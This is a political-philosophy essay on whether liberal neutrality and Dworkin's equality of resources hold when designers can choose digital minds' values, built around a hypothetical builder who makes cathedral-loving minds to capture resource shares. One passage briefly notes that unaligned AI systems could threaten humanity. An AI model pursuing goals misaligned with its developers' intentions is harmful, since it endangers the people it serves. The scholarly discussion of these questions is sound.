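# Liberal neutrality when designers choose the values of digital minds

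## Equal resources, neutrality and designed minds

Liberal neutrality is the view in political philosophy that the state should not take sides between its citizens' conceptions of the good, meaning their own views of what makes their lives go well. Richard Arneson, a critic of the position, introduces it in *Liberal neutrality on the good* (2003) as a generalization of religious tolerance. Just as a tolerant state does not take sides between Catholics and Protestants, a neutral state does not do so between the ascetic and the wine collector.

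Neutrality gets harder once there is wealth to divide, because dividing it fairly requires a way to compare what people have. Resourcism is the view that justice requires comparing people's resources (money, land, goods) rather than their welfare. Welfarism about distribution is the view that justice requires comparing how well people's lives go, measured by pleasure, satisfied desire or something else. Some liberals who care about equality are resourcists partly because they value neutrality. They argue that each person should get a fair share and be free to spend it on whatever they think worth having.

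These liberals had human beings in mind, whose values come from many sources and are not planned by anyone. Their view may one day have to cover digital minds as well, meaning artificial minds that matter morally for their own sake. Whether any exist today is unsettled. If they come to exist, a designer will decide what they value, by writing code, by training them, or by keeping some candidate minds and discarding others. The designer can choose these values while knowing the allocation rule, which fixes how much each mind, human or digital, receives. Nobody seems to have published an argument on exactly what follows for neutrality, but liberal theory and a smaller literature on digital minds provide material for one.

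### Why not equalise welfare?

The best-known resourcist is Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, who set out his theory in a two-part article in 1981 and later in the book *Sovereign Virtue*. He began with the rival view, equality of welfare, under which a state transfers resources among people "until no further transfer would leave them more equal in welfare" (quoted by Arneson in *Dworkin versus equality of welfare*). The view is appealing because money is worth having only for what it does for people's lives, which seems a reason to measure welfare instead of money.

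Dworkin replied with the case of Louis, who has cultivated expensive tastes. Louis gets less enjoyment than his neighbours from the same income, so equality of welfare requires them to give him money until his welfare matches theirs, which leaves each of them a little worse off. Clayton (2002), in *Liberal Equality and Ethics*, describes the usual egalitarian reaction that nobody need condemn Louis for his tastes, but nobody should have to finance them either. Louis can keep his tastes but must accept lower welfare.

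A further objection, which matters more for neutrality, is that many people don't organise their lives around welfare. Louis is one of them. He thinks his life would go worse without fine wine, and he would refuse to swap his tastes for cheaper ones that are easier to satisfy. Clayton argues that Louis therefore cannot in good faith complain that he has less satisfaction than others, since he cares little about satisfaction as such. Any official list of goods by which a state might measure disadvantage faces the same problem, because somebody will always doubt the value of something on the list.

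### The auction

Dworkin's alternative starts with castaways on a desert island where nobody owns anything yet. John Locke told a similar story, in which people may take what they like provided they leave enough and as good for others. According to *Dworkin's Auction* (2022), a set of Pomona College course notes, Dworkin drops that proviso because he doesn't assume there will be enough.

Each castaway first gets the same number of clamshells to use as money. Then everything on the island goes up for sale, and people bid for what they want. The auctioneer keeps splitting the lots and rerunning the sale until every lot has a buyer and nobody wants another auction. Dworkin wrote that the auction would have no appeal as a way of dividing things equally if people had struggled ashore with different sums in their pockets. Williams and Otsuka disagree about this passage in *Equality, Ambition and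 Insurance*.

Suppose three castaways hold a hundred shells each, and the island has twenty acres of vineyard and twenty of pasture. Two of them want only vines and the third wants only sheep. The two vine-growers bid their two hundred shells on the vineyard, so it sells at ten shells an acre and each gets ten acres. The shepherd is the only bidder for pasture, and his hundred shells buy all twenty acres at five shells an acre. He ends up with twice as much land as either of the others, yet their shares are equal, because he took nothing the others wanted. If he had wanted vines too, vineyard would have sold at fifteen shells an acre and each of the three would have had under seven acres.

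The price a person pays for something therefore measures its opportunity cost, which is what other people forgo when that person has it. A critic at Mises Wire, a libertarian outlet, quotes Dworkin as saying that the size of someone's share is "fixed by asking how important, in fact, that resource is for others". In the Pomona notes' example, a tiny flat in Manhattan is equal in value to a large ranch in Wyoming.

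Dworkin checks the result with the envy test, under which a division is equal only if nobody prefers another person's bundle of resources to their own. The test concerns preferences between bundles, not feelings, so a division can pass even if a castaway bitterly resents the shepherd, as long as he wouldn't trade bundles. Clayton notes that passing the test is necessary for equality but not sufficient. If everyone received identical bundles, nobody could prefer anyone else's, but the goods might suit one person well and be useless to everyone else. The auction corrects for this by letting people's own wants decide what goes into each bundle.

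The castaways' shares do not stay equal for long, since crops fail and people fall ill. To correct this, Dworkin lets castaways buy insurance against bad luck. For misfortunes that nobody could have insured against, such as a disability from birth, the state pays what people would on average have insured for if they had not known who would suffer them. Clayton (2000), in *The Resources of Liberal Equality*, states the underlying principle that shares should be sensitive to differences in people's ambitions but not to differences in their circumstances. Louis therefore bears the cost of his love of wine because it is an ambition, while others help a person born unable to walk because that is a circumstance.

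The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Dworkin drew the line of responsibility in the wrong place. In Cohen's example, which Clayton reports, Paul has an expensive taste for photography that he never chose, while Fred has a cheap taste for fishing. Cohen would compensate Paul but leave Louis to pay his own way, because only Louis brought his tastes on himself. Dworkin replied that people are responsible for the tastes around which they build their lives, whatever caused them. Among human beings, the dispute concerns fairly marginal cases. But a designed mind would be like Paul in all its values, since another agent chose every one of them. Neither Cohen nor Dworkin extends the argument this way, but it is hard to see how either side could avoid it.

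### What "neutral" means here

Equality of resources has a claim to neutrality because, under the envy test, each person judges the bundles on offer by their own convictions. Clayton gives the example of someone who takes badly paid work serving others. If she wouldn't exchange her job and income for a banker's, she isn't disadvantaged, and no official has to decide whether service is more or less worthwhile than banking.

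Opportunity cost matters here too. Suppose a government subsidised humanist societies because it thought a secular life better than a devout one. On Clayton's account, the humanist would have more resources devoted to his goals than the believer has to hers, so the subsidy violates both equality and neutrality.

But "neutral" has two meanings, and the dispute about designed minds depends on the difference between them. A rule has neutrality of aim when nobody adopts it to favour any conception of the good or justifies it by ranking such conceptions. It has neutrality of effect when it leaves every conception of the good equally easy to pursue or equally likely to win adherents. Both definitions follow Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), except that Patten separates aim from justification and the first definition here combines them.

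Patten gives the example of a local authority that lifts a long-standing ban on team sports on a public field and lets any group sign up to play whatever team sport it likes. If the councillors have no opinion about which sports are worth playing and simply want people to use the field, the new rule is neutral in aim. But it is not neutral in effect, because the town has many softball players and only a handful of cricketers. Softball becomes much easier to play, while the cricketers, who still can't get a proper game together, gain almost nothing.

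The cricketers' case wouldn't trouble most liberals. Patten observes that almost no policy is neutral in its effects, not even the least controversial liberal ones. Freedom of association puts dull and unpopular ways of living at a disadvantage, and a fair distribution of wealth does the same to people with expensive tastes. The island auction disadvantages Louis in this way. A defender of equal resources therefore claims only neutrality of aim, and showing that some values do better than others under her rule doesn't refute her.

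Neutrality of aim also has a weakness, since it permits too much. Patten imagines legislators who establish a state church because they expect it to make the government's authority more secure, and who have no view on whether its doctrines are true. Their aim favours no religion for its own sake, yet most people would say the policy plainly breaches neutrality. Patten thinks the policy is at fault because it accommodates different faiths unequally, regardless of its intent or effects, and he bases a third conception, neutrality of treatment, on that idea.

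### What a designer changes

Dworkin's castaways arrive on the island with their ambitions already formed. The auction takes those ambitions as given, and the envy test does not depend on where they came from. This seems reasonable for human beings. Parents, churches and advertisers all influence children's convictions, but none can determine them exactly, and few have taxes in mind when they try to shape them.

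In their 2020 draft *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom explain that a human child has a default course of development that parents can leave alone, but a machine may not. Its programmers have to choose some training objective or set of preferences, so they may not be able to take a hands-off approach. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that a human engineered to want something might have other dispositions that conflict with it, whereas a designer might build a digital mind unified enough to have no such conflict. The preferences could be almost anything, and their examples include a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars and another that wants somebody to press a particular red button at least once.

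Software can also be copied, so a designer who has made one such mind can quickly make many more, given the hardware. Shulman and Bostrom apply this to universal basic income, the proposal that the state pay everyone the same regular sum. If digital minds have as strong a claim to it as humans do, and their numbers grow quickly, the equal payment has to fall, eventually below what a human needs to live on.

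Shulman and Bostrom are mainly concerned with minds that get far more welfare than humans can from the same resources, and so seem to have a stronger claim on them. Resourcism only partly protects against manipulation by designers. Under equality of welfare, a designer could build minds with very expensive tastes and the state would have to pay to satisfy them, as it would for Louis. Under equality of resources, the designer would gain nothing by this, because a mind's share doesn't grow with the cost of its tastes. (This comparison is an inference from the two theories. Shulman and Bostrom don't make it.) That counts in resourcism's favour, but the designer still controls how many minds there are and what each of them will do with its share.

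### The cathedral

In a hypothetical case built from the theories above, ten people live on an island and hold equal shares of its resources, as Dworkin's auction would give them. One wants a cathedral that his share can't pay for, and the other nine have different plans for their shares. Without stealing or lobbying for a subsidy, he builds digital minds that want only that cathedral.

The islanders accept that these minds matter morally, so each new mind gets an equal share. The new minds all spend their shares on the cathedral. If there are enough of them, the cathedral gets built, and the other nine islanders have less than before for houses, boats and vineyards.

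The allocation rule has worked as intended. The islanders gave the new minds shares because they are minds, without ranking anyone's values, and would have done the same for minds that wanted a football stadium. Every mind, human or digital, holds an equal share. Once the islanders rerun the auction with the new bidders, the distribution also passes the envy test. The nine would no doubt prefer the bundles they had last year, but the test only compares everyone's current bundles with each other. The cathedral minds wouldn't trade bundles with anyone, and they pay the full price for the stone, which reflects what others forgo.

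Still, this looks a lot like one man spending other people's money on his own idea of the good. Dworkin and Patten would both have objected if he had persuaded the council to tax the nine for his cathedral. He achieved much the same result through a rule whose appeal was that it prevents this.

A resourcist can fairly reply that people have always spread their values by having children and winning converts, and that liberals don't call the allocation rule biased when a church grows. This reply partly applies to the island, but the cases differ. A preacher who converts a neighbour doesn't add to the number of shares, and the neighbour could have told him to go away. Parents do add a person with a claim to a share, but they can't settle what that person will care about thirty years later, and they can't create a thousand such people in a few days. The designer can both spread values and add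 claimants without these limits, which have kept conversion and parenthood from mattering much to a theory of equal shares.

The closest parallel to the cathedral case in the literature is a remark by Shulman and Bostrom about elections. If people could make exact duplicates of themselves, they write, constitutions would probably change to stop elections going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones", perhaps by making the creator share his own voting power with his copies. Nobody would say that the principle of one person, one vote had favoured a particular party, but people would still want to fix the problem. A vote, however, is only a unit of power, whereas Dworkin's equal share is supposed to respect each person's own convictions about how to live. So if the cathedral builder has found a flaw, it is a more fundamental problem for the theory of equal shares than the clones are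 for the theory of voting.

That flaw could be either of two things. One possibility is that the neutrality is empty. People are supposed to judge their bundles by their own convictions, but here someone else wrote those convictions in advance, with the resulting shares in mind. Perhaps that doesn't matter as long as the minds endorse the values they now hold, or perhaps it makes the word "own" meaningless. This is a question about justification, so observing what designers do won't answer it.

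The other worry is about incentives. An allocation rule that gives every new mind a full share seems to reward making minds that will spend their shares as the maker likes, and a different rule would presumably reward something else. The steering effect is the influence an allocation rule has on which minds get made and with what values. Whether there is such an effect, and how strong it is, depends on what minds cost to build, who can afford them and what the builders want.

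The two problems can occur separately. If a designer who has never heard of the allocation rule fills the island with cathedral-lovers on a whim, the rule has influenced nobody, but it is still doubtful whether those minds judge their shares by their own convictions. Or every mind on the island might hold its values as authentically as any human does, while the rule keeps shifting the population towards whatever the people who can afford to build minds want.

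## The case that equal resources stay neutral whoever chose the values

A defender of equal resources can accept every fact in the cathedral case and reply that neutrality restricts the reasons a state may act on, but doesn't guarantee anyone a particular result. The islanders gave each new mind a share only because it was a mind. That reason doesn't rank cathedrals above boats, and it doesn't depend on how the mind came to want one or the other.

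Shulman and Bostrom suggest a principle that supports this indifference to origins. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in 2014, and it holds that beings that function alike and have the same experiences are equal in moral status, even if one was born and the other was built. Suppose two digital minds love cathedrals in the same way, but one came to love them over twenty years and the other has loved them since its first minute because a programmer wanted it to. A state that gave a share only to the first would penalise the second for its history. Shulman and Bostrom claim only that the status is equal, though, and it is the resourcist who infers equal shares from this. They also warn that digital minds may differ from human beings in ways that affect how we ought to treat them.

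The defender can also explain why the builder did nothing neutrality forbids. On Clayton's reading of Dworkin, private people may use their resources to encourage others to live as they think best, and many liberals regard this as an ordinary part of civil life. A church may pay for missionaries when a government may not. One reason Clayton considers for the difference is that a state has no life of its own to lead, whereas a private person does, and would lose part of it if he couldn't spend money on his convictions. He doubts that the difference is fundamental. If a state subsidy is wrong because it interferes with people working out for themselves what is worth doing, a private subsidy interferes in the same way.

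So far the defender has answered the accusation of favouritism, but the accusation of emptiness is harder to answer this way, because even a perfectly impartial rule can fail to provide what made it attractive. Equal shares were attractive because each person would judge their share by their own convictions. The islanders' good reasons can't show that the cathedral minds are doing that.

### Rawls and his critics

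Liberals have faced a similar complaint since the 1970s, when critics raised it against John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, talents or conceptions of the good. He called this imagined choice the original position. Since the people in it don't know what they will want, they compare principles by looking at primary goods, such as liberties, income and wealth, which are supposed to be useful whatever one's plans.

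Thomas Nagel, another American philosopher, replied in 1973 that this starting point was less neutral than it looked. In a passage that Patten quotes, he wrote that it seemed to presuppose an individualistic ideal, in which the best anyone can hope for is "the unimpeded pursuit of his own path". As Adrian Piper explains in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, Nagel's concern was that primary goods are less useful to people whose idea of a good life depends on their relations with others. Once the veil lifts, these people may find that they have committed themselves to arrangements that go against their deepest convictions.

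Adina Schwartz made a related point in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973). Rawls assumed that people behind the veil would prefer more primary goods to fewer. According to Piper's summary, Schwartz argued that this assumption would produce a society built around a preference for more wealth, which someone who left the original position and discovered she was a socialist couldn't accept.

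Rawls responded to such criticism in "Fairness to Goodness" (1975). Part of his answer was that people are responsible for their ends, and he developed this in a 1982 essay that Kymlicka quotes at length in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989; much of it reprinted in Farrelly 2004). Rawls agreed that primary goods make no special provision for people with expensive tastes, but he thought this was an objection only if it is unreasonable to expect people to manage with the preferences they have. In his view, anyone who says it is unreasonable seems to regard citizens as "passive carriers of desires". He held that citizens can form and revise their ends, and that those with modest tastes have presumably adjusted them over the years to the income they could expect.

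The argument that people are responsible for their own ends works better against Louis and his wine than against Schwartz's socialist. Her aims aren't expensive, and if she has more wealth than she wants, she can give it away. But even if she is responsible for her ends, she would still have to live among institutions whose designers assumed that more wealth is better.

A different reply is that the starting point isn't neutral and doesn't need to be. Rawls moved in this direction in his later book *Political Liberalism*. According to Clayton's *Liberal Equality* (2013), the later Rawls looks for principles that citizens with very different ethical beliefs could all affirm, without resting those principles on the truth of any of the beliefs. Patten notes that Rawls by then used "neutrality" reluctantly and only for constitutional essentials.

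Patten goes further and calls neutrality a "downstream" value, meaning that one can have non-neutral reasons for being neutral. The United States might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway because it wants to remain friends with Sweden. In the same way, Patten's state is neutral because it values giving everyone a fair opportunity for self-determination, a value he does not claim to be neutral about. He therefore does not see Nagel's objection as a problem for his view.

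Patten defines self-determination as pursuing the conception of the good that one actually has, whether or not it is valuable. This seems to help the defender of designed minds. A mind that wants only a cathedral does actually want it. Patten would refuse a conception neutral treatment mainly because it was hostile to others' self-determination, and this mind's aim is not. But Patten was contrasting actual conceptions with valuable ones, not considering whether an implanted conception counts as actual.

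### Which neutrality liberals claim

Kymlicka clarified what liberals had meant by neutrality, starting from a distinction that the philosopher Joseph Raz had drawn. Neutrality could require the state to help or hinder all ways of life to the same degree, or only to avoid acting *in order to* help some over others. Kymlicka calls these consequential and justificatory neutrality, and they correspond closely to neutrality of effect and neutrality of aim. Raz thought Rawls wanted the consequential kind. Kymlicka argues that Rawls can't have wanted it, because both main parts of Rawls's theory conflict with it.

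One part is civil liberty, which lets some ways of life win followers from others, an effect liberals have always counted as a benefit of freedom. The other is the fair division of resources, which gives people like Louis no extra money for their expensive tastes. The remaining claim is that the state doesn't justify its actions by publicly ranking ways of life. In Rawls's words, conceptions of the good "are not evaluated at all from a social standpoint".

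Merrill (2017), in *Ronald Dworkin et la neutralité de l'État*, reports that nearly all philosophers who write about neutrality consider neutrality of effect neither plausible nor desirable, partly because a state that tried to achieve it would have to intervene far more than liberals would like. Merrill himself, however, thinks unequal effects are hard to dismiss as irrelevant. Tahzib (2019), in an Oxford doctoral thesis, defends an account of neutrality that covers the consequences of state action as well as its justification.

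Designed minds give liberals another reason to stay with the majority here, although none of these writers mentions it. If a state promised to make every conception of the good equally easy to pursue, designers could manipulate that promise as easily as they could manipulate equality of welfare. If it promised to keep every conception equally popular, it would have to make boat-loving minds to match each new batch of cathedral-loving minds.

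Kymlicka also explains why it would be dangerous to let officials judge ways of life. He expects such judgements to favour articulate people and entrench the majority's existing habits, while minorities would have to describe their practices in whatever terms the majority found most palatable. His worry applies to digital minds too. If a panel decided which of them held their values authentically enough to deserve a share, its members would presumably be human, at least at first, and a mind with strange but sincere aims would have a harder time convincing them than one built to sound familiar. Even if the test concerned only where the values came from, unfamiliar values would probably attract most of the suspicion.

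But he tolerates unequal effects partly because of how they come about. He describes a cultural marketplace in which people compare ways of life and move towards the satisfying ones, so that the worthless ones tend to die out. Cathedral-building didn't become popular on the island this way. Nobody took it up after comparing it with other ways of life, and the people who preferred boats still do.

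Kymlicka admits that liberals haven't adequately defended their faith in such non-state processes, and that a neutral state may sustain a free culture only in some times and places. It might fail to do so in a society where designers manufacture adherents. In that case, a liberal who follows Kymlicka would have reason to want more than neutrality, but she wouldn't have to say that equal shares had become biased.

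The dispute over Rawls therefore shows that part of the complaint about the cathedral is old, and that liberals dealt with it by giving up any claim about effects. That doesn't answer the newer part, which is that someone made sure the cathedral minds' values would fit the rule, whereas Nagel's communally minded citizen and Schwartz's socialist suffered under it because their values didn't fit.

### Paying for tastes one did not choose

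The defender's best argument against the charge of emptiness comes from Dworkin's treatment of expensive tastes. In the earlier example, Louis cultivated his love of wine. Suppose instead that he grew up in a family of wine merchants and had little say in acquiring the taste. Clayton explains that, for Dworkin, Louis should still pay for it. He may not be *causally* responsible for his taste, in that he didn't bring it about, but he is *consequentially* responsible for it, in that he must bear the cost.

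The reason is the same requirement of good faith that stopped the original Louis from complaining about his lower welfare. People can call something a handicap only if they treat it as one in their own lives, and this Louis is as glad to have his palate as the original was.

Like Louis, a mind designed to love cathedrals didn't choose its aim, though somebody else did choose it, which isn't quite true of Louis. But the argument depends on whether the mind endorses its aims, rather than on who or what caused them. If the mind would refuse an operation that replaced its love of cathedrals with a love of boats, it can't claim that the love is a handicap. By the same reasoning, a mind that hated a craving its designer gave it and wished to be rid of it could ask for compensation, since it does treat the craving as a handicap. Clayton discusses only human cases, so both applications are inferences.

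Rawls's account of responsibility is harder to extend to designed minds. He held people responsible for their ends because they can revise them and could have foreseen what income to expect. A mind that a designer has locked into one aim can't adjust that aim to the income it foresees, so with respect to that aim it is a passive carrier of desires. A resourcist who follows Rawls can therefore treat designed minds like anyone else only if they can revise their ends, while one who follows Dworkin needs only that they endorse the ends they have.

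Dworkin does give the origins of a person's goals some weight when he discusses what makes a life go well, rather than who should pay. He thinks a life benefits someone only if they endorse its main aims as right for them, which they can do even if someone else first chose those aims. His example is a child whose parents force him to take piano lessons and who later accepts that the lessons made his life better. But Dworkin also thinks people should identify for themselves what is worth doing, and he calls this the most important part of the challenge of living. According to Clayton's 2013 paper, Dworkin's later book *Justice for Hedgehogs* holds that people fail to live well if others choose their projects for them, or if they never ask whether those projects are worth pursuing.

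A cathedral mind could therefore live rather badly by Dworkin's standards and still have no claim on anyone else for the cost of its tastes. The two judgements are compatible, but they are slightly awkward for a defender of equal resources. Dworkin prefers resources to welfare partly because a state that measures everyone's welfare takes over each person's task of deciding what it means to live well. In the cathedral minds' case, a designer had already taken over most of that task.

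She could avoid the awkwardness by detaching equal resources from Dworkin's ethics. Clayton suggests doing this for other reasons. He worries that citizens who reject Dworkin's account of the good life couldn't regard laws based on it as their own, so he tries to recast the theory as a set of political principles that people with many different ethical views could accept. On this version, nobody has to show that the cathedral minds are living authentically before giving them a share. But the defender can no longer use authenticity to explain why equal resources are better than equal welfare, and needs another explanation.

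This argument from responsibility rebuts the charge of emptiness if endorsing a conviction is enough to make it one's own. The cathedral minds judge their shares by convictions they endorse, as the theory requires, so the envy test measures something real. The strength of the rebuttal depends on whether a designer can produce the endorsement along with the aim.

### Parents, schools and advertisers

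The most natural defence of designed values is that nobody chooses their values entirely for themselves. Parents, schools and advertisers have always influenced what people want, and liberals don't adjust anyone's share of resources because of it. If a religious school produces devout graduates, the state doesn't give them a smaller share. On this view, a programmer influences values as parents and schools do, with different tools. The comparison needs testing, because a programmer may shape values more precisely than a parent, can do so on a larger scale, and may know the allocation rule in advance.

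How precisely someone can control another's values matters more than one might expect. Shulman and Bostrom observe that human cultures routinely pass on their norms through education, dialogue and admonishment, but that a proposal to genetically engineer eggs and sperm to instil particular dispositions would be more controversial. They think part of the worry is that such methods exert detailed control while bypassing the child's own mind and will. A lecture at the dinner table has to persuade the child, who may end up believing the opposite.

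Suppose the island's resources come to 100 units, so that each of the ten islanders starts with 10, and the cathedral requires 60 (the numbers are invented). New minds bring no resources and receive equal shares. If the builder adds N minds and a fraction p of them adopt his aim, the cathedral's supporters together hold 100 × (1 + pN) / (10 + N) units.

A designer can set p to 1. Thirteen new minds are then enough, because fourteen supporters in a population of twenty-three hold nearly 61 units. Suppose instead that he is an ordinary father whose children take up his cause three times in ten. With thirteen children, the supporters hold about 21 units on average, and with a thousand they hold just under 30. The average never goes above 30, because the supporters' share of the island's population approaches three-tenths as the family grows. Unless the father can make his influence more reliable,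 he can't expect to get his cathedral by having more children.

So precision has an effect that more effort at ordinary persuasion or parenting wouldn't have. This weakens the comparison with upbringing, since parents' unreliability in passing on their values was part of what stopped equal shares from rewarding them.

Scale by itself is less of a problem for neutrality. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. They expect that societies would then restrict reproduction, because otherwise a few enthusiasts could soon bankrupt any welfare system. Nobody chooses the babies' values here. Equal shares become unsustainable for any population that grows fast enough, and a state could limit the growth without ranking anyone's conception of the good. Scale raises a worry about values only when someone also chooses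 those values precisely.

Liberals want people to know the rule for distributing resources, even though this knowledge may at first look like the most suspicious feature of design. Rawls expects citizens to form their ambitions in light of what they can reasonably expect to receive. Dworkin, in a passage that Kymlicka quotes, says that the cost of our resources to others should influence what life each of us decides to lead. It is also not unusual for someone to shape other people's wants with the rule in mind. A travel company that hears of a coming rise in state pensions may start advertising cruises to pensioners, trying to create a taste that public money will pay for, and nobody concludes that the pension has stopped being neutral.

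The pensioners, however, could ignore the brochure, and they had a claim to their pensions before the company took any interest in them. The cathedral minds owe both their taste for cathedrals and their claim to resources to their builder. Rawls's citizens adjust their own aims to the share they expect and live with the results themselves, while the builder adjusts other minds' aims and gets the cathedral he wanted.

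Designing minds also reverses Rawls's original position. People behind the veil of ignorance choose a rule without knowing their own values, so nobody can tailor the rule to suit themselves, whereas a designer knows the rule and tailors the values to it. The veil still serves Rawls's purpose, because the rule itself favours no one's plans, but it doesn't stop anyone from leaving the rule alone and changing the population instead.

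The comparison with upbringing shows that outside influence on values is nothing new and can't by itself make equal shares an empty form of neutrality. It doesn't show that precise influence is equally harmless when it is exercised with the equal-shares rule in mind.

### No default to defer to

Another argument applies to digital minds but not to children, because programmers, unlike parents, may have no default course of development to leave alone. Shulman and Bostrom use this point when they discuss whether people may engineer new minds to support the rights and privileges of existing humans. They say that if programmers have to choose some preferences anyway, one might think it reasonable to choose whatever has more desirable consequences.

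This does weaken the charge of emptiness, which was that somebody else wrote the cathedral minds' convictions. If there is no default, somebody else shaped the starting convictions of every digital mind, including the ones with broad and generous interests that nobody would challenge. The charge then gives no reason to doubt the cathedral minds in particular. Anyone who presses it consistently has to say that no digital mind judges its share by its own convictions, which is a strong claim about beings who, by assumption, matter morally for their own sake. The lack of a default also makes it harder to judge the rule by its effects. Patten points out that neutrality of effect requires a baseline for comparison, and there is no obvious way to say which values digital minds would have had if nobody had steered them.

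Programmers have to give a mind some values, but they don't have to choose those values to benefit from its share of resources. One programmer might give a mind a love of ships because she needs a shipwright, and another might do it because he wants other people's resources to go into his fleet. Neither had default values to use, but only the second was exploiting the rule of equal shares. Programmers can also avoid choosing values by not making the mind.

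The argument is weakest when the designer is the state. The defender holds that neutrality restricts only public reasons, so a private builder may act on any view of the good. A government agency that makes digital minds cannot use this defense, and "more desirable consequences" may well mean citizens whose values the government prefers. The agency could reply that it has no opinion about how anyone should live and only wants a stable society, but Patten's legislators could say the same about their state church.

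## The case that neutrality must also bind the designers

The charge of emptiness has so far been a suspicion about the cathedral minds. As an argument it has three steps:

1. Equal resources is neutral because it defers to each mind's own convictions. The mind that holds a share decides what the share is good for, and no official does.
2. A designer wrote the cathedral minds' convictions, knowing the rule of equal shares.
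3. So when the rule defers to the cathedral minds, it defers to their designer.

If this is right, one islander's idea of the good governs fourteen shares (his own and those of thirteen new minds), while each of the other islanders' ideas governs one.

A defender can't easily deny the first step, since it is her reason for preferring resources to welfare. If she says that the rule defers to nobody and only hands out equal shares, then identical ration boxes would do as well as Dworkin's auction. The second step is a fact about the case.

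The remaining step, to the third, relies on the unstated premise that deferring to a conviction means deferring to whoever put it there. This is not always true. An army that excuses a Quaker from fighting defers to her conscience and not to her parents', although they raised her in a pacifist church. But a bank clerk who acts on a typed letter does defer to the customer who dictated it, not to the secretary who typed it. Whether a cathedral mind is more like the Quaker or the secretary depends on what makes a conviction somebody's own, which philosophers dispute for human beings too.

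Another response accepts the argument but makes its second step false by barring designers from writing a mind's convictions. The rule could then defer only to the mind itself. On this view, the earlier defence was wrong to say that neutrality binds only the state, because equal shares would be neutral only where the makers of minds are under a similar constraint. Philosophers have argued for decades about a closely related question, whether parents may choose their children's genes.

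### Capacities and life plans

Nicholas Agar, a New Zealand philosopher, defends "liberal eugenics". The old eugenics tried to breed citizens to a single official model, whereas under the liberal kind the state stays neutral and parents choose by their own values. Agar (2012), in *Eugenesia liberal*, the Spanish translation of an article from 1998, sees a threat to liberalism in his own proposal. Liberals had assumed that if a state provides for all its citizens, present and future, it also provides for the ways of life they follow. Genetic engineering could make that assumption false. If engineers systematically removed the love of art from future people, the state could satisfy everyone who will ever live without providing for art, and a way of life would disappear.

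The cathedral builder exploits the same gap from the other side. He adds people to a way of life instead of removing them.

Agar's solution depends on a distinction between life plans and capacities. A life plan is a person's considered view of what matters most to them, and a capacity is a trait, such as intelligence or strength, that helps them carry out a plan. He thinks engineers may learn to change capacities but will never be able to choose life plans, because people have to form plans in their own minds. Plans also depend on culture and chance events. Five minutes of a hospital drama may make one child want to be a doctor, and a grumpy uncle may put another off shogi (Japanese chess) for life. A small boy who loves the outdoors could end up guiding rafting trips, writing environmental policy or fighting forest fires, which require different abilities.

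Agar argues that parents shouldn't tailor a child's capacities to their own favourite life plan, because they can't know which plan the child will adopt. A stockbroker's quick aggression would handicap a poet. He proposes a principle modelled on John Rawls's difference principle, which permits an unequal division of goods only if it helps everyone, especially the worst off. Under Agar's principle, parents may alter a child's genes only in ways that improve the prospects of every life plan the child might adopt, especially the plan that would otherwise go worst.

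The bioethicist Robert Sparrow noticed how much of this argument depends on a prediction about technology. Sparrow (2010) writes in *Liberalism and Eugenics*, "If we could engineer life plans, his argument would collapse." The argument relies on parents' inability to select life plans accurately, rather than on respect for different ways of life, and Sparrow calls this a strange sort of argument for liberalism.

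Sparrow also doubts that the principle works for human children, because hardly any improvement would help every life plan. Some members of Deaf culture regard even hearing as an obstacle to the life they value. Good health could frustrate someone who, like Mother Teresa, wanted a life of fortitude and sacrifice, since too easy a life gives no chance to show either. He also asks why the principle should apply only to genes that parents have altered. If an unsuitable set of capacities is bad for a child, it is just as bad when nature supplies it, so a consistent principle would require parents to level out natural talents until everyone was a jack of all trades.

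Sparrow also asks why parents should care about the prospects of a way of life they despise, when no actual person suffers if nobody adopts it. Agar would answer that parents love the child who might adopt it, but Sparrow thinks parental love sometimes depends on shared values and can end when the child rejects them. He also thinks that parents can't set aside their own beliefs about what is good when they ask what would be good for their child, and that they would be failing the child if they tried.

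Sparrow concludes that liberals face a dilemma. If they let parents choose, today's prevailing opinions about good and bad lives will shape the next generation. If the state instead protects children from their parents' choices, officials have to judge which lives are good, and the new eugenics starts to look like the old. Sparrow thinks liberals should let parents choose and accept that this will probably reduce human diversity over time.

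### When the maker can choose the plan

Agar's obstacles would not stop a designer with full control over a digital mind. The designer can choose the mind's surroundings as well as its wants, so the culture it grows up in is no obstacle. Accidents need not be an obstacle either, because the designer could run thousands of copies through different experiences and keep only the version that ends up wanting a cathedral every time.

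The requirement that a life plan pass through the person's own mind is a more interesting obstacle. Agar says that a man who spends his life in front of the television without ever deciding to doesn't have a life plan centred on television. By the same reasoning, a cathedral mind that had never considered anything else might have no life plan. This wouldn't help a defender of equal resources, because the rule would then have no convictions to defer to. And a designer could presumably build a mind that does reflect and reliably decides in favour of cathedrals.

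Designers of present AI systems don't have such control. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, name two dangers that acceptable AI development should avoid: creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity, and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. The first danger exists partly because engineers can't yet reliably give a machine the goals they intend. So for now something like Agar's premise may hold for machines too. But researchers are trying to change that, for good reasons unrelated to cathedrals, and a theory of justice would be weak if it depended on their failure.

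If they succeed, Agar's principle loses its rationale. He held parents to general-purpose capacities because a child equipped for one life might want another. A designer who sets both the wants and the abilities avoids this risk, and can build a mind that wants to lay stone and does it superbly. Following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, Agar judges a life by whether the person has a sense of what matters, whether they achieve it, and how much pleasure and pain they experience. A cathedral mind could do very well on all three. Agar accepts the general point, writing that if engineers could select plans as well as capacities, they could produce good lives almost exactly to the order of society or parents.

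Sparrow's objections to the principle also change when designers replace parents. His complaint that the principle overlooks natural talents no longer applies, since a mind written from scratch has none. His doubt about motives grows stronger. A parent may love a child who turns out differently from what they hoped, but a firm that builds minds to order may feel no such love for its products, and it has customers to satisfy.

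The dilemma is more serious for designers than for parents. The parents in Sparrow's argument are numerous and disagree, but he still expects their choices to converge because they respond to the same prejudices and market pressures. Designers might be few, and under equal shares each mind they make would have a claim on resources, so leaving them free to choose would give them influence over how people spend wealth as well as what people believe. If the state regulated their choices instead, officials would have to approve or reject the ends that designers propose to install. It is hard to see how they could do this without ranking conceptions of the good.

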